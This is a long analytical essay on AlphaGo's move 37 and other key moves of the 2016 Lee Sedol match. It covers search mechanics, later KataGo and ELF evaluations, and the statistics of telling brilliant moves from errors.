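The best-known number about move 37 comes from an interview Redmond gave the day after the game. He said one of the programmers had "dug into the files" and found that the possibility of playing the move was "something like one in ten thousand", but admitted that he didn't really understand the mechanics. Fan Hui explained the number more clearly in 2019, as the chance that a player would select that move.

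The one-in-ten-thousand figure is the policy network's probability for P10, its estimate of how likely a strong human was to play there. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, the network learned from games by players ranked sixth to ninth dan on an online Go server, and more than a third of those were handicap games. The figure is therefore a rough guide to what strong online players would do, and it doesn't mean that one professional in ten thousand would have found the move.

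Even so, the figure was very low. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 empty points, and someone choosing one at random would hit P10 about 30 times as often as the network predicted. Silver and colleagues printed the network's probabilities for only one position, and they left out everything below 0.1%, a threshold ten times the figure for move 37.

Some popular accounts wrongly present the one-in-ten-thousand figure as AlphaGo's chance of winning. The program that Silver and colleagues describe resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at less than 10%, so it would have resigned at one in ten thousand. The figure isn't the chance that AlphaGo would play the move either, since that also depended on the search. Some of the confusion may come from an interview published by the University of Toronto, which uses the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4.

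The figure shows that the policy network, which was trained on human games, initially rated other moves as more likely. Redmond had also learned from human games, and he too expected Black to play somewhere else.

### How the search reached the move

Redmond said the move had been "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" until analysis pushed it to the top. This could happen because the selection formula adds a move's average result, Q, to its bonus.

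In this example, the odd move has P = 0.0001, which is the reported figure, and the other numbers are invented. A natural move has P = 0.4 and a steady Q of 0.10, or a 55% chance of winning, and has received four-fifths of the first 50,000 simulations. The odd move has a Q of 0.16, or a 58% chance, but the search can't estimate this until it tries the move.

| Simulations so far | Natural move: visits and total | Odd move: visits and total | Next choice |
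|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 visits, 0.125 | 0 visits, 0.050 | Natural move |
| 50,000 | 40,000 visits, 0.111 | 0 visits, 0.112 | Odd move, for the first time |
| 50,001 | 40,000 visits, 0.111 | 1 visit, 0.216 | Odd move again |
| 90,000 | 40,000 visits, 0.115 | 40,000 visits, 0.160 | Odd move, which takes the lead |

The totals cross only at about 50,000 simulations. The first result is good, so the search keeps returning to the odd move.

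The early results could be misleading because AlphaGo only added a new position to its search tree after about 40 visits, and until then it evaluated the position after the odd move without comparing White's replies. After that, the simulations increasingly concentrated on White's best replies. If one of them had refuted the odd move, the odd move's average would have dropped below the natural move's total, and the search would have gone back to the natural move. A move could only collect tens of thousands of visits if its average held up against those replies.

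AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most, because a few freak results can distort an average. This rule could have counted against a good move found late in the search. At 70,000 simulations in the example, the odd move already has the better average but only half as many visits. To allow for this, Silver and colleagues had the program extend its search when the most-visited move was not the one with the best average.

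At the 10,000 positions a second that Hassabis mentioned, the whole example takes about nine seconds. AlphaGo used its full two hours in this game, or roughly a minute for each of its moves. The search can take longer to reach the odd move, however. If the natural move had a Q of 0.30, AlphaGo would not try the odd one until it had run about 370,000 simulations, which takes 37 seconds. It would then need about another half a minute to give the odd move the most visits. That would fit Redmond's description of a move at the edge of the search. AlphaGo also kept the relevant part of its tree between moves and continued searching while Lee was thinking, so it may have started to examine P10 before Lee played Q11.

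The example also shows that Bailey went too far in inferring a very high value from the move's low probability. A low probability mainly delays the first try, and after enough visits a small advantage in Q is enough for the search to choose the move. AlphaGo's estimate for P10 may have been only slightly higher than for a more ordinary move.

Bailey argues more convincingly that the move was not inevitable. The training involved many random choices, so a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have learned the value of such moves from its games against itself. Still, P10 was not just the product of one training run. KataGo, a different Go engine, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same point, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

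## How good was move 37 by later measures?

The day after the second game, Kenneth Regan asked in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* who besides AlphaGo could check the human commentators' opinions. Within three years, other programs could. Facebook AI (2019) quoted a claim that almost every competitive professional in Korea was analysing games with its free engine, ELF OpenGo. KataGo, another free engine, appeared the same year. Both learned from games against themselves, as AlphaGo's successors had, and both play better than the AlphaGo of 2016.

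These engines broadly agree that move 37 was good, but that Black had other moves about as good and that move 37 did not decide the game.

### What KataGo's numbers mean

According to KataGo's main developer, a recent version of the engine's policy network gives P10, the point AlphaGo chose, a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's policy network gave it about one in ten thousand.

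The two figures differ by a factor of 2,500, but they measure different things. AlphaGo's network had learned to predict the moves of strong human players, so its figure means that such players would almost never choose P10. KataGo's network learns to predict what KataGo itself will choose after a search, so a figure of 25% means that P10 is a normal candidate for an engine trained on its own games. At most two other moves can have had a higher probability, since three would bring the total above 100%.

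In the invented example in the previous section, AlphaGo's formula led it to try the odd move only after about 50,000 simulations. With a probability of 25% and everything else unchanged, it would try the move on the second simulation. The developer therefore calls P10 an intuitive move for a modern network. He also doubts that anyone could find it by calculation alone, because the position has no critical tactics to work out. The likely continuations are easy to see, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves.

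The developer also reports that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Even a perfect move only preserves the value of a position, so this doesn't count against move 37, though people often repeat it as if it did. The move's quality depends on how much worse the alternatives were, as these invented chances of winning illustrate.

| Position | Before the move | After the best move | After the next-best move |
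|---|---|---|---|
| Only one good move | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| Several good moves | 55% | 55% | 54% |

Finding the only good move saves the game, even though the evaluation stays at 55% in both rows. The unchanged evaluation at move 37 shows that P10 was not a mistake. It also suggests that KataGo's search had not missed the move, since an engine's estimate can jump after a strong move that its search had missed.

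The developer said that both players had other, roughly equal options. This undermines the claim that move 37 decided the game, and it puts the move in the lower row.

He also thinks Lee's reply at P11 was fine. If Lee had answered badly, the evaluation would have swung towards Black on move 38, and it didn't.

Another commenter, who is not an expert player, reads KataGo's analysis slightly less favourably and says that move 37 was very good but P11 was optimal. This is compatible with the developer's view that several moves were about equal, because P11 may have scored only slightly higher. When scores are that close, the ranking can change with the engine version or the length of the search.

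In the AI Sensei analysis, KataGo played an extra exchange before P10, which may explain the difference. Anyone who looked only at KataGo's first choice for move 37 would conclude that AlphaGo had played a second-best move, even though KataGo was about to play P10 too.

The two commenters disagree about Lee's reply. One thinks P11 was the best move on the board, while the developer says White could have played other moves with about the same result.

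### ELF's view of the opening

Bill Spight, a contributor to the forum thread *O Meien on AlphaGo*, reviewed the Go program ELF's commentary on the game in November 2019. ELF's choice for move 37 was E12, on the far side of the board and also five lines from the edge. It rated AlphaGo's move, P10, at most four percentage points lower, which Spight considered within ELF's margin of error.

Spight also reported ELF's ratings for several other moves, which help put those four points in proportion. The loss for each move is the drop in the player's chance of winning compared with ELF's first choice.

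| Move | Player | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 9, an approach to the lower left corner | AlphaGo | 7 |
| 15, the early peep | AlphaGo | 5 |
| 16, the reply to the peep | Lee | 10½ |
| 37, the shoulder hit | AlphaGo | 4 at most |
| 40, a move into the centre | Lee | 1½ |

By this measure, the worst of these moves was Lee's move 16, played 21 moves before the shoulder hit. Lee answered AlphaGo's peep by connecting his stones, whereas ELF would have played a peep of its own, aimed at a weakness in Black's shape. If ELF is right, Lee's move helped AlphaGo more than the choice between P10 and E12 could have helped or hurt it.

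Move 37 has held up better than AlphaGo's peep, which also broke the accepted rules and which people also came to admire. In the 2017 book that the thread summarises, O Meien reported that top players quickly adopted the peep, and he explained why its timing was good. But a strong British amateur with the username Uberdude wrote that later versions of AlphaGo rated it a bad move if White answered correctly.

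ELF's percentages are rough. An engine spends most of its search on the moves it already rates highly, so its rating of another move may be based on very few simulations. According to the opening page of *O Meien on AlphaGo*, in one position from the first game ELF ran 31,500 simulations for its first choice and only one for the move Lee played. Spight warned readers several times not to treat ELF's choices as authoritative.

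KataGo is a much better judge than any human commentator, but it isn't infallible either. Lantz's *go lives* describes a three-game match in 2026 between KataGo and the Korean professional Shin Jinseo, who began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, so a top professional can beat KataGo with a small head start.

However, move 37 was played in the kind of position these engines evaluate best. KataGo's developer says professionals still sometimes calculate better than the top engines in sharp fights, where one exact sequence decides the outcome, but he has never heard of a human outplaying them through better judgement in a quiet position with many reasonable moves. ELF and KataGo could still share a blind spot, because they were trained in similar ways, but there is no sign of one here.

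O Meien reached a similar conclusion before ELF and KataGo did. He imagined White defending the right side in the normal way after P10, and thought most professionals would have been happy with White's territory there. He could find nothing concretely good about Black's position, except that the centre was beginning to look black. In John Fairbairn's summary, O was reluctant to call AlphaGo's strategy in the centre correct. He seems to have considered its strange moves "not bad moves" rather than superior ones.

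### Did the move decide the game?

In a text for a 2019 exhibition, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, Hassabis calls move 37 the critical move that helped AlphaGo win and speaks of its "decisive role". This is the best-known statement of that view. He gives no analysis there, but other people's accounts of the game provide a reasonable case for it.

Kierulf argued that move 37, the shoulder hit at P10, justified AlphaGo's early peep near the bottom of the board, where Black ended up with ten points. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) put Black only a few points ahead at the end and reported that Lee had been outclassed in the centre during the middle game. Move 37 faced the centre, and if it helped Black there, it could easily have been worth more than the final margin.

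But the same argument would make many other moves decisive too. P10 won the game only if Black would have done worse without it, and KataGo's developer says Black had equally good alternatives. Kierulf's ten points don't change this, because with a different 37th move AlphaGo would probably have made its points elsewhere.

A better defence of the decisive reading is that engines may underrate how well the move works against a human. KataGo's evaluation assumes that both sides will keep playing like KataGo. Lee was at his best in complicated fights, but P10 led to a game of quiet judgement over a large area, where engines have their greatest advantage. It could have lowered Lee's real chances more than the evaluation shows. Some of the equally good alternatives might have done the same, though, and AlphaGo can't have chosen P10 for this reason, because it had learned from games against itself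 and had no information about what Lee found difficult.

### Did it unsettle Lee?

Regan thought P10 was a blow in human terms, though it did not win the game analytically. He compared it to the effect of Deep Blue on Kasparov, who by Regan's calculations played about 200 rating points below his usual form in their match. A 200-point drop is roughly the difference between winning half of the available points and winning a quarter.

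The best evidence that move 37 shocked Lee is how long he took to reply. That left him less time for later moves, and Motherboard reported Yoo Changhyuk's view that Lee made mistakes in the countdown periods. An extra quarter of an hour might have prevented some of them.

If move 37 upset Lee, it did not make him play badly at once. His answer at P11 was good, perhaps the best available, and ELF rated his following move only 1½ points below its first choice. His damaging reply to the peep came before move 37.

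An explanation that begins with move 37 also leaves out Lee's state of mind and his earlier play. Lee had lost to AlphaGo the day before and may have been unsettled before the game began. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had taken territory in the opening and let AlphaGo take the initiative, which was not Lee's usual style. Redmond thought Lee had also played out of character in the first game, which he blamed on an unfamiliar opening Lee had chosen to confuse the program.

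The commenter who called move 37 not quite optimal is right that a surprising move can, in principle, have a psychological effect even if it is random. But the commenter's example, the bug in Deep Blue, is a poor one, since Kasparov denied that it had affected him and there is little evidence that it did.

On this evidence, move 37 was a sound move that broke a convention. It may have used up some of Lee's time and suited AlphaGo's strengths. Neither effect has been measured, but the ELF and KataGo evaluations are fairly consistent in showing that Black could have played elsewhere without losing much.

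### How a sound move became a brilliant one

At first, people singled out move 37 much less than they do now. Hassabis posted during the match that AlphaGo had made "a number of creative moves" in the second game. In emeraldemon's forum thread, Uberdude praised two brilliant moves by AlphaGo, the shoulder hit at move 37 and an invasion at R10 in the first game.

The invasion, move 102 of the first game, also had a good claim to fame. Fairbairn mentions that Hong Min-p'yo, a Korean ninth-dan professional who wrote a book on the match, considered it a truly divine move. Redmond thought it had surprised Lee, but Redmond himself had been expecting something like it, so viewers did not see a famous commentator pick up the stone and try to put it somewhere else. Few people outside Go have heard of move 102. The difference in fame seems to come more from how the commentators reacted than from how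 good the two moves were.

A year after the match, Baker and Fan described AlphaGo's innovations for DeepMind. They wrote that its greatest strength was "not any one move or sequence" and did not discuss move 37, although Fan had called it beautiful. They picked out an early invasion of the corner and a new version of a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword. At least one professional had already tried the early invasion in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won a tournament game with the new Magic Sword.

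In 2019 Hassabis wrote that move 37 had "changed the game of Go forever". The move may have helped make shoulder hits more popular. When Fairbairn asked that year how engines had changed the way players talk about Go, he and others said that shoulder hits and peeps, among other subjects, now came up more often. But KataGo's developer says other surprises from Go engines have had a much bigger effect on how professionals play.

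In the same exhibition text, Hassabis sensibly argued that a move is truly creative only if it is effective as well as original, since anyone can play an original move by choosing a point at random. Move 37 passes this test because it was unusual and kept Black's chances intact. It would still have passed if AlphaGo had later lost through an unrelated blunder. But Hassabis based his praise on the move's supposedly decisive role in the result, a claim that professionals in Korea could already check with engines.

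Later retellings make stronger claims. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, by the online Go school Go Magic, first explains why the move looked wrong and then says that "the move worked". It describes how the stone connected distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups and prepared future attacks, and states that no professional would have chosen it. Readers could easily conclude that AlphaGo won because of the move, but a single win is weak evidence that any one move was good. The story would be less exciting if it included the engines' evaluation, which rated the move roughly as good as E12.

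### "Move 37" as a label

By 2025 people were using "move 37" for any creative and highly effective idea from an AI that no human would consider. Some used it to suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, provides something special that imitating humans never can. One person who used the phrase this way had never played Go. They offered between $50 and $100 for a thorough explanation of the move after realising how much it had influenced their views about AI.

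The original move fits parts of this label. It surprised experts, and it was effective in that it preserved a good position. But it wasn't more effective than every move a human might have played, since KataGo rates other moves about equal. "No human would consider" is also too strong, because Takemiya had made even higher moves of this kind decades earlier, and a professional who trains with modern engines might well look at P10 today.

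The move gives some support to the argument about reinforcement learning, because self-play led both AlphaGo and KataGo to a good move that imitation had nearly ruled out. AlphaGo's policy network, which imitated human games, gave P10 a very low probability, and the search chose it with the help of a value network trained on self-play. KataGo, which learned by playing itself, suggests the move almost immediately. These results don't show that imitation could never produce such a move, especially with more games like Takemiya's to imitate.

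KataGo's developer thinks "move 37" has become the name of a concept, and that the move itself is not the best example of it, though not a terrible one. The commenter who disagrees slightly with him about the move's quality makes a similar point with the story of the frog in slowly heated water, which people find useful even though real frogs jump out. That is a fair defence of the phrase as a figure of speech, but not of the 2016 game as evidence that machines find winning ideas beyond human reach, because Black had several other good moves and Lee found a good reply in about 15 minutes.

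## How did observers recognise AlphaGo's real mistakes?

After AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, some observers began to doubt that any human could recognise its mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), who writes about the risks of AI, expressed this doubt most strongly in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He argued that if a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional has misjudged one of them. He compared spotting AlphaGo's errors to spotting profitable patterns in share prices by eye.

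He posted this during game 3, and AlphaGo lost the next day. He then added a note saying that the defeat had partly invalidated his argument. He now thought AlphaGo played many "stupid" moves that were too clever for humans to follow, plus a few that really were stupid. Commentators had several chances to tell the two kinds apart as they watched the rest of the match.

### Move 78 and the reply

Lee played White in game 4. He took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, and then had to break into it. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Lee had been trying this plan since game 2, but it had not worked before game 4.

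Lee's 78th move was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones. The diagram shows the middle of the board, with B for AlphaGo's stones and W for Lee's.

```
13  B . . W . . B W
12  W . . . . B B W
11  . . . B 1 B W B
10  . B . 2 3 . W B
 9  . . W . B . W .
    G H J K L M N O
```

Point 1 (L11) is the wedge. AlphaGo answered at point 2 (K10), and White's stones in the centre eventually broke out. The forum thread that apetresc (2016) started that day, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, is mostly about point 3 (L10). A black stone there would have threatened to capture the wedge by leaving only one empty point beside it.

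K10 did not look absurd. Irpan (2016), a machine-learning researcher who wrote up his thoughts after each game, notes that some professional commentators were considering the same reply.

### When AlphaGo's estimate fell

Hassabis was watching AlphaGo's numbers and posting about them on Twitter. He first wrote that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87" and that DeepMind was in trouble, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. He then corrected himself and put the mistake at move 79. In a third message, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he wrote that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87".

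AlphaGo therefore made its mistake eight ply before its estimate fell. It ran a fresh search for each of moves 81, 83 and 85 and still did not find the problem. An engine's estimate drops when its search discovers a problem, which can be well after the move that caused it. Even Hassabis, who had better information than anyone else in the building, first blamed the move at which the estimate fell.

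At least one professional, Kim Myungwan, found the right reply, L10, without seeing any of these numbers. He was commentating live for the American Go Association with Lee Hajin, another professional, and could find no good continuation for White after it. Nobody in the thread recorded whether he worked this out before move 87. Other strong players missed it. An Younggil, an eighth-dan professional who later published analysis of L10, said he had not seen the move while watching. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, checked the broadcasts by Gu Li and Ke Jie, two of China's best players, and found that neither had looked at L10 when discussing the wedge.

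After move 87 AlphaGo played a series of much worse moves. Even Irpan, who had played only about ten games of Go, thought the one at S11 was awful. But according to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, the commentators wondered whether the baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would work in the end. AlphaGo had already made them look foolish several times that week. The article treats Hassabis's messages as the evidence that these were real mistakes this time.

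The first journalist to ask a question at the press conference said that experts had found the moves senseless but had not dared to say so, and asked what would happen if a medical system gave bad advice and doctors assumed it could see a bigger picture. In Irpan's account, Hassabis answered that AlphaGo was a prototype, that the match was itself a test, and that healthcare software would need stringent testing. That is a fair answer about when to release a system, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do when a well-tested system recommends something that looks wrong.

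### Why the bad moves kept coming

Irpan had worked with the same family of search methods. He explained that when every sensible move probably loses, a search that maximises the chance of winning may choose a wild move that wins if the opponent misses the correct reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move gives AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning. A crude threat scores 25%, because in some simulations the opponent fails to answer it. AlphaGo plays the threat, Lee answers it, and AlphaGo has lost a couple of points and its chance falls to 17%. On the next turn the search makes the same comparison from a worse position.

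Irpan had seen this in noughts and crosses. When his program faced two separate threats to complete a line, it blocked neither and put two of its own marks in a row, because its only chance was to get another turn. AlphaGo had no model of Lee, whereas a human in its place would assume that Lee could see an obvious threat, and would try to limit the damage and wait.

The British Go Association similarly describes the moves as strange ones that seemed to test Lee and cost points. Lee had been in his countdown periods since about move 90, but he kept answering accurately. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

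Irpan trusted this account more than any other, though he called all such accounts guesswork. It covers only the moves after 87, so it doesn't explain the original mistake at move 79. The policy network had given Lee's wedge a probability of about one in ten thousand, so AlphaGo had probably searched it very little before Lee played it. Once he had, the low probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on the reply. Its estimate of its chances stayed high for another eight moves, so a second minute would probably not have helped.

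Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones, discussed its error after move 78 in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. A forum member summarised his slides in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by wineandgolover. Huang listed two possible causes, both with question marks: the correct reply might have been too deep in the tree for the search to find, or the value network might have seen too few similar positions in training. He said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The member who summarised the talk had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more, which would fix the problem without revealing which cause was right. Someone in the audience asked how many more such holes AlphaGo had.

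### Did the wedge work?

Gu Li called Lee's wedge a divine move. On the day of the game, Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. Google DeepMind still calls it "God's Touch" and presents it as being as inventive as move 37.

Redmond changed his mind within a day. DeepMind's researchers went over the key points with him on Sunday night after the game and again at breakfast. On Monday, Garlock found him convinced, after careful review, that the wedge did not work. An reached the same conclusion. In his main line, Black plays L10 and several moves later protects against a cut with a quiet stone at G10. Kim had also covered that line and thought it was not good enough for White. Cho Hyeyeon, another ninth-dan professional, wrote that the wedge failed even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

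A few people looked for a way out for White. One amateur in the thread found a sequence in which White broke out after L10, but then noticed a black move he had overlooked. Another member passed on an analyst's more modest idea, in which White gives up on breaking out, takes about ten points off Black's territory at the top and gains about 15 on the right. The analyst thought White's game would be difficult but close enough to continue. However, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) says that KataGo, a stronger engine, would have kept a comfortable lead for Black.

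Lee claimed less for the move than his admirers did. He said at the press conference that he had expected the attack to be easier and had feared he was losing again. He played the wedge because he could find no other move, and the praise puzzled him.

If KataGo is right, Lee was losing before move 78 and was still losing after it. The wedge still wasn't an error, because every alternative also lost. Solomon first called it "the strongest bluff", then withdrew the word because a bluff is a move that the player knows to be inferior. The wedge was probably White's best try. It was brilliant because it set a problem that AlphaGo got wrong and An also missed, but observers who called it a winning move were judging it by the result, as they had with move 37.

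Google gives the wedge the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played as move 37. Later engines rate move 37 as good but find a working reply to the wedge, so the figure doesn't show whether a surprising move is sound.

### The early error in game 5

Two days later AlphaGo, playing White, got into a fight in the lower right corner. *Game 5*, a commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou for DeepMind that draws on AlphaGo's own data, describes the fight in detail. By move 57 many live commentators had seen that Lee was in trouble, because AlphaGo could connect some stones and Lee could not then capture them. If AlphaGo's group escaped, the game would be over immediately. AlphaGo played a different exchange at move 58, Lee answered, and the group died.

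People described AlphaGo's apparent mistake in very different ways on the same day. The official match report, under Hassabis's name, says that an early move "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". But a Hassabis tweet reprinted in Fortune (2016) calls it "the initial big mistake". BuzzFeed News' *Why It's A Good Thing That A Machine Just Beat A Human* says that DeepMind called it a "bad mistake", apparently during the game. Irpan heard that AlphaGo had failed to recognise a known tesuji, a clever local tactic that strong players learn from books. Redmond placed the apparent mistake earlier, at move 48, and the British Go Association reports that he thought it lost only about five points.

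The wording in the official report is odd, since DeepMind had good reason after game 4 to take an apparent blunder seriously. It may just have been tactful. It also left open a question that the live commentators had already partly answered, because they could point to the move White should have played.

AlphaGo's estimate hardly reacted. Fan and colleagues give its chance of winning at several points in the game.

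| After move | AlphaGo's estimate | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | AlphaGo had protected a corner |
| 58 | Barely changed | The white group died |
| 68 | Above 70% | AlphaGo had made a large profit elsewhere |
| 80 | 76% | Lee had retreated with move 79 |
| 90 | 84% | Lee's attempt to reduce White's centre had failed |
| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo had protected another corner |
| 144 | 92% | The endgame was near |

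Move 58 may have been a mistake even though the estimate in the table stayed high, because the estimate also stayed high just after the mistake in game 4. A missed opportunity is even less likely to lower the estimate. If the search never found the connection that would have won at once, the estimate before move 58 didn't include that win, so losing the chance wouldn't have lowered it.

The later figures are better evidence, because this time the estimate kept rising. Fan and colleagues judge that move 58 was foolish if the aim was to find the best move, and that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game, but they do not think White was behind afterwards. AlphaGo's next big move, at 60, would have failed earlier in the game, but now Black's refutation would have let White bring the dead stones back to life. This gives some support to the official report's suggestion that the sequence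 was effective, though nobody has given a reason to prefer the sequence to the simple connection.

The error may have hurt Lee more than AlphaGo. In Fan's account, Lee went "from hell to paradise" when the white group died, and overrated his position from then on. At move 79 he could extend into the centre or make his group safe, and he chose safety. Fan thinks Lee would have extended nine times out of ten. AlphaGo's own analysis also rated the extension higher, after which the outcome would have remained uncertain.

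After hesitating to call AlphaGo's moves bad in game 4, the commentators made the opposite mistake in game 5, two days later, and looked for another collapse. Irpan noticed that Chris Garlock kept asking Redmond whether the latest move was a sign of one. BuzzFeed News quotes a commentator who joked that the program was remembering game 4 and "getting a bit upset". AlphaGo won when Lee resigned after 280 moves, about two and a half points behind.

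### Points that AlphaGo gave away

Slack moves were harder to judge than either of these errors because they did lose points. Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two moves to choose from, and assume for simplicity that its margin is the same whether it wins or loses.

| | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 95% | 90% |
| Margin either way | ½ point | 10 points |
| Average result | +0.45 points | +8 points |
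| Average on AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The ambitious move has the best average score, but AlphaGo chooses the safe one, which halves the risk of losing. A commentator who counts territory sees AlphaGo give up nine and a half points.

Irpan objected to Go players' usual explanation of AlphaGo's choices, that it preferred a likely small win to a less likely large one. AlphaGo did not compare the two, because it was never given the winning margins.

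Humans have a good reason to want a bigger lead, because a one-point lead is not safe if a player's count may be off by two points. Irpan thought that a program didn't need the bigger lead because it had an exact measure of its own uncertainty. He wrote that after game 2, but game 4 showed that an estimate of 70% could be badly wrong.

Late in game 2, AlphaGo gave up some points, which many commentators called a mistake but Irpan called consolidation. His rule was to suspect that an odd move traded points for safety if the program went on to win, especially if the move came in the endgame. This is a sensible bet, but an observer can't use the rule until the game is over.

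During the match, people tried to infer AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances from its moves. They took a slack move to mean that it was ahead and an aggressive one to mean that it was behind. Irpan saw some correlation but thought people read too much into it. Fan's data supports the inference in one case. When AlphaGo chose a solid jump at move 100 of game 5 and left its centre unprotected, Fan took this as a sign of optimism, and the estimate was indeed around 85%. But AlphaGo also threw away points in game 4, when it was losing, so an observer can't tell whether the program is ahead or behind just from seeing that a move loses points.

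Even if observers correctly guess a program's estimate of its position, that estimate may be wrong. In December 2017 Redmond reviewed a game between two later versions, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) reports that he felt Master was "closing up shop", as it had done when winning against top humans. He therefore wondered whether it had misread a life-and-death problem some 60 moves long. Master may have been playing safe because it wrongly evaluated its position as winning.

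AlphaGo sometimes seemed to lose points that it had not lost. A viewer of the Seoul broadcasts recalled that Redmond thought a move in the top right corner was big and was surprised when AlphaGo ignored it, but later worked out that it was worth about one point. The viewer suspected a human bias towards corners and edges. This is one person's memory, but it shows how a commentator could wrongly think AlphaGo had made a large error, and how a careful count could correct that judgement.

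### What could people check during a game?

The most useful test available to everyone was a concrete refutation. L10 refuted move 79 in game 4, and the connection refuted move 58 in game 5. Anyone could put the moves on a board and look for a defence, and later players and engines could repeat the work. But somebody had to find the refutation first. An failed to see L10, so the commentators' silence about a move should not be treated as evidence that it is sound. A quiet move like 37, which has no critical tactics around it, may have no refutation to find.

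AlphaGo also produced its estimate during the games, but outsiders saw it only when DeepMind chose to share it. The reporter for Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* sat near David Silver, first author on the AlphaGo paper, and asked him in whispers how game 1 was going. Near the end, Redmond told the audience it was still "very close". Hassabis, who knew the estimate, frowned and shook his head, and then Lee resigned. DeepMind published the full commentaries with AlphaGo's assessments only in September 2016, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016).

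The British Go Association quotes Hassabis as saying that his team became less confident towards the end of game 2 because the professionals kept changing their minds about who was winning, even though the team could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning climb. The estimate was right that day, but three days later it was wrong for eight moves.

The one public clue that AlphaGo's estimate had fallen was the time it took over its moves. A member of the thread about the wedge posted a chart of these times for game 4. AlphaGo spent its usual minute on move 79 but longer on move 87, when Hassabis says the estimate fell sharply. Deep Blue had a rule that made it think longer when its score dropped, and AlphaGo may have done something similar. A viewer timing the moves might have noticed a change, but would not have learned from it that AlphaGo had made the mistake four of its own moves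 earlier.

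## What evidence can separate a brilliant move from an error above the judge's level?

The professionals who took move 37 for a mistake had excellent instincts about Go, but they had formed those instincts by watching people, who make mistakes in every game. The same instincts can fail even an alert expert when the player rarely makes mistakes.

Suppose experts watch 150 of a program's moves, and flag 80% of its real errors and 5% of its sound moves. These figures are invented.

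| | Weak program | Strong program |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 30 | 3 |
| Sound moves | 120 | 147 |
| Errors that the experts flag | 24 | 2.4 |
| Sound moves that the experts flag | 6 | 7.4 |
| Share of flagged moves that are errors | 80% | About 25% |

The experts are equally skilled in both columns. Four in five of their flags are correct for the weak program but only about one in four for the strong one, mainly because the strong program makes so few errors. To be right four times out of five with the strong program, they would have to flag only about 0.4% of its sound moves instead of 5%.

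In practice the experts would probably do worse than this, because a strong program's remaining errors are hard to see and more of its sound moves are ones people don't play. If the experts caught 40% of the errors and flagged 10% of the sound moves, only about one flag in 13 would be right.

In the example, only 2% of the strong program's moves are errors, but 25% of the moves that experts flag are, so a flag makes an error about 12 times as likely. A flagged move is therefore worth examining, but the flag alone doesn't justify calling it a mistake, because most flagged moves are not errors. The experts also miss one error in five, so an unflagged move can still be an error. The example doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion, during the third game in Seoul, that an observer should always side with the machine.

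Evidence about a surprising move should not depend on how odd the move looks. The kinds below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and I would rely only on a proof to settle by itself whether a move is sound.

### The result of the game

AlphaGo's win in the game where it played move 37 is weak evidence that the move was good, though many people took it as proof. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the move was sound, leaving AlphaGo with a 50% chance of winning, or that it was an error that lowered the chance to 48%. After the win, the probability that the move was sound rises from 50% to 50 / (50 + 48), or about 51%.

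To detect a two-point loss, someone would have to play many games from the position after the disputed move, play as many from the position after the alternative, and compare the results. Select Statistics gives the usual formula for such comparisons with its online calculator:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of games from each position, and p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of winning. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives 5% significance, which means that if the moves are equally good, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test finds a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With chances of 50% and 48%:

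n = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

That makes about 19,600 games in all, or more than 53 years at one game a day.

Detecting larger errors takes far fewer games, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A table from Cambridge's MRC CBU, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, gives 389 games from each position to tell 50% from 60%, and 21 to tell 50% from 10%. So even a move that throws away most of a player's chances takes more than one game to detect statistically, though someone can usually point to the refutation of an error that large.

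The same arithmetic applies when developers of the chess engine Stockfish test a change to their program. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, they use a sequential test, which keeps a running tally and stops once the results clearly support one conclusion. This requires fewer games when a change is very good or very bad. The test measures the whole program, so it doesn't identify which moves made the difference.

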